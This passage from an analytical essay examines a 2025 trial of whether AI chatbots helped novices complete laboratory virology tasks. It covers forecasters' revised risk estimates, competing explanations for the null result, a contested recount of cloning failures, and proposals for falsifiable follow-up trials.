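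Keeping the same estimate could be reasonable, since someone who had predicted the trial's result learned little from it. But accurate forecasters were no less likely than the others to revise downward. Of the 15 whose predictions about the trial were best, six (40%) lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it. Of the other 50, 20 (also 40%) lowered theirs. If surprise had driven the revisions, the less accurate group should have lowered their estimates more often. However, the less accurate group may have made bigger cuts, and even the best forecasters may have expected more uplift than the trial found.

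The resurvey had no control group, a weakness that critics often find in uplift studies. Everyone learned the trial's result, saw other people's forecasts and lived through three more months of AI news. The spread of risk estimates narrowed considerably, which Parry and colleagues attribute to the result and the shared forecasts together. Some people may have moved toward the group's estimates, which could also explain why nine raised theirs after a reassuring result. The institute could have separated these influences by telling a random half of the forecasters the trial's result before surveying them again and the other half afterward.

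Forecasters also said what they would conclude if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold uplift would therefore slightly more than double the estimated risk, which makes sense if beginners account for only part of it. If a third of the 0.3% rose in proportion to beginners' success and the rest stayed fixed, a fivefold rise in success would give 0.7%. A tenfold rise would give 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that forecasters gave for a trial in which half of the participants succeeded.

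These answers provide a rough check on whether forecasters revised enough. Suppose a forecaster thought success rates of 25% and 5% equally likely, and would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. That forecaster's estimate should have fallen from 0.5% to 0.3% after the result, a drop of 40%. The actual median fell by a third. The comparison is loose because the hypothetical trial used newer models, but it doesn't suggest that the forecasters as a group ignored the evidence.

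They cut their estimates of what beginners could do more sharply than their estimates of outbreak risk. This is also reasonable, because the trial measured beginners' abilities directly but did not measure how many people want to cause an outbreak.

### Four explanations for the null result

The trial didn't show the large effect that some people had expected, and they had to explain why. Those who had expected no effect were eager to say why they had been right. Four explanations became common, and more than one could be true.

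**Practical skill is the barrier.** *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the trial with Zhang and colleagues' study, in which AI greatly helped novices with written tasks. It concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Participants' preference for YouTube supports this view, because a video can show hand movements that a chatbot can only describe. The commentary adds that a novice might avoid the physical work by designing an experiment with AI and having trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out.

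The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. If practical skill were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with the tasks that depend most on that skill. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, yet the AI group had its clearest lead there. More than half of the internet-only group also managed it without a mentor. The AI group fell behind in molecular cloning, which begins with planning on a computer. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group requested its first cloning materials sooner, but that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

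One interpretation is that the models were too weak, so the trial showed what AI could do in the summer of 2025 but little about what it can do now. Hong and colleagues themselves mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer mistakes when analyzing DNA sequences.

But newer models still make serious planning mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of whether models can plan complete cloning experiments, found that the best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the tasks that required developing a protocol. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once. A beginner would still have to recognize the correct attempt, and the failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, with mistakes only a knowledgeable reader would notice. The trial's cloning task was simpler than ordinary cloning, so a model that fails many of these tests might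 still help with it.

One interpretation was that the trial tested the wrong group by studying novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published a week after the trial's results, reports that most of the biosecurity experts interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virology postdoc, than about novices. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that expertise may explain why their result differs from reports of AI speeding up trained scientists' work.

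The trial recruited only beginners, so it provides little evidence about how much AI would help experts. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people with the skills to carry out an attack seem to want to, so even a large uplift for experts would matter mainly for those few.

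In its own summary, Active Site explains the result by the trial's small size. It says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result, and that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample. This is a fair defense of someone who predicted a doubling, but not of someone who predicted a very large effect.

### Recounting the cloning failures

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published the most detailed attempt to explain the result, a recount of the cloning failures. They checked what each person with AI used in their last attempt, rather than what the person had requested. Of the 60 people who had requested materials, 27 used the wrong ones and another four used the right ones with an unsuitable method.

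| People with AI who requested cloning materials | Original coding | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at the planning step | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

In the original figures, nearly everyone planned correctly and then failed at the bench, as someone who thinks tacit knowledge matters would expect. The recount shows that planning was also a barrier, stopping about half of the people who requested materials, but bench work still stopped 59% of those who got past planning.

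With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% rate runs from about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate "could be as high as" 41%, because nobody knows whether the people with unworkable plans would also have failed at the bench.

Using the last attempt may also bias the count. Someone who started with a good plan, botched the bench work, and then switched to the wrong materials would count as a planning failure, which would make bench work look easier than it was. Someone who followed bad advice for weeks and found the right plan just before the trial ended would count as a bench failure, although the bad advice had used up most of the time. Coding every attempt would show how often each of these happened.

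Better planning might have helped the AI group. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This would have been a substantial effect, though less than a doubling.

Better cloning advice would have changed the primary outcome less. Only 14 of the 77 people with AI succeeded at virus production, so even if everyone in the group had succeeded at cloning, at most 14 (18%) would have completed all three core tasks. The median forecaster had predicted 27%. Bad cloning advice therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the forecast and the result, unless people who finished cloning sooner would have used the extra time to succeed at virus production.

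### How far to trust the recount

Rodriguez and colleagues did their recount after the trial's result was public, so registration could not have protected the recount the way it protected the primary outcome. They could still have registered their coding rule before opening the notebooks, but their description of the recount doesn't mention doing so. The coders knew that everyone they were judging had used AI, but they could have judged each plan without knowing whether the person eventually succeeded.

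A more important limitation is that the recount covers only the AI arm. The original coding may have been just as lenient with the internet-only arm. If a recount found that 40 people in the internet-only group had workable plans, compared with 29 in the AI group, AI advice would look actively harmful at the planning stage, which would support the view that the models were too weak. If it found only 20, AI would have helped people plan, but the internet-only group would have done much better in the lab, since 14 of its members (70% of those with workable plans) completed the cloning task. That result would be hard to reconcile with the view that the models were too weak. The trial team kept laboratory notebooks for both arms, so researchers could settle this without recruiting new participants.

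The people who did the recount were close to the trial. Hong and colleagues thank teams at SecureBio and RAND, including Jon Sanders, for help with the trial's design and operation, and Nelly Mak for comments on the manuscript. Sanders and Mak both co-wrote the recount. Mak also co-wrote Jia and colleagues' essay, published nine days earlier, which argues that laboratory inexperience is a weak barrier. Jasper Götting, who sat on the trial's attendance committee, now leads SecureBio's AI group, according to Donoughe in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*.

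SecureBio also had an interest in the answer because it created the Virology Capabilities Test, and the trial had cast doubt on whether high scores on such tests mean that novices will succeed in a laboratory. Those scores are easier to defend if the models' specific mistakes explain the trial's result than if written tests measure the wrong thing.

The recount may still be right despite these concerns. The people who did it had helped run the trial, so they knew the data well and had little reason to discredit it. Their main point is also sound, since requesting the right materials along with several wrong ones is poor evidence that someone knows what to do. But a second group, including a skeptic, should recode both arms without seeing the final results before anyone relies on the 41% figure.

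### Explanation or rescue

Any null result can have many causes, and researchers often learn which ones matter only by examining what happened. Explaining a result afterward is therefore acceptable in itself, but it becomes a way to protect a belief from being tested when no evidence could count against the explanation.

The recount passes this test because the notebooks might have shown that nearly everyone used the right materials, which would have ruled out bad planning advice as the main cause. But Rodriguez and colleagues chose a step where they thought AI could give correct advice, so their finding may not apply to the rest of the trial.

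Another useful check is whether people would apply the same reasoning to the opposite result. Anyone who now says that novices were the wrong group should have been ready to dismiss a finding of large uplift. A skeptic who cites the null result as proof that practical skill matters should accept the success at cell culture as evidence against that view. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because they thought it required much tacit knowledge, so deciding only now that it never did would be changing the view to protect it from the evidence.

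Another good sign is that a person who offers an explanation for the result also concedes something, instead of using the explanation to ignore the trial. Righetti, who helped lead the trial, argues in METR's post that such trials might underestimate what AI can do in the real world, partly because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. But Righetti also accepts that the result suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

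In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. Batalis notes that a valid result can still fail to support a broader claim. Active Site measured how often beginners, mostly undergraduates, completed certain tasks within eight weeks. That supports neither "AI can't help people make biological weapons" nor "today's models would have helped." Asking these questions is a good way to expose overstatement on both sides, but it can't show which explanation of the null result is right.

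### What the next trial could refute

Each of the four explanations implies something different about future trials.

| Explanation | What its supporters should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical skill is the barrier | Newer models improve planning, but most people still fail at the bench | Bench success rises sharply with newer models and no human teaching |
| The models were too weak | With newer models, more people plan correctly and complete the cloning task | Planning does not improve, or it improves and completion does not |
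| Novices were the wrong group | People with some training gain more from AI than beginners do | Trained people gain no more than beginners on tasks of suitable difficulty |
| The trial was too small | A larger trial with similar models finds a modest benefit | A large trial rules out even a modest benefit |

The second explanation is the easiest to test, because the recount identifies a particular step, gives a starting figure of 29 workable plans among 77 people, and concerns models that are available now. But Rodriguez and colleagues predict only that future studies "could find greater uplift," which would remain true whatever the next trial found. A firmer prediction would include a number, such as at least 32% of people with AI completing the same cloning task. A trial of the original size would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the difference between that and 18%,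 so the next one should be larger.

The claim about sample size is harder to test because companies have replaced the models used in 2025. If a larger trial with newer models finds an effect, researchers won't be able to tell whether the first trial missed an effect or the models improved. Testing the claim about novices requires a separate trial with trained participants. Before it begins, the claim's supporters should say how much extra uplift they expect.

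After forecasters learned the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, compared with the four who succeeded in 2025. Another trial of that size couldn't distinguish the 7% forecast from no progress, but it could show that the forecast was much too low. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of 12 or more people succeeding would be less than 1%.

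A trial could also separate the first two explanations directly by adding a third arm, given a correct written plan for a harmless cloning task but no AI. If planning was the main problem in 2025, people in this arm should do much better than people with only the internet. If most of them still failed, even a chatbot that never made a planning mistake would leave the practical barrier largely in place. The trial would need about 115 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 32%.
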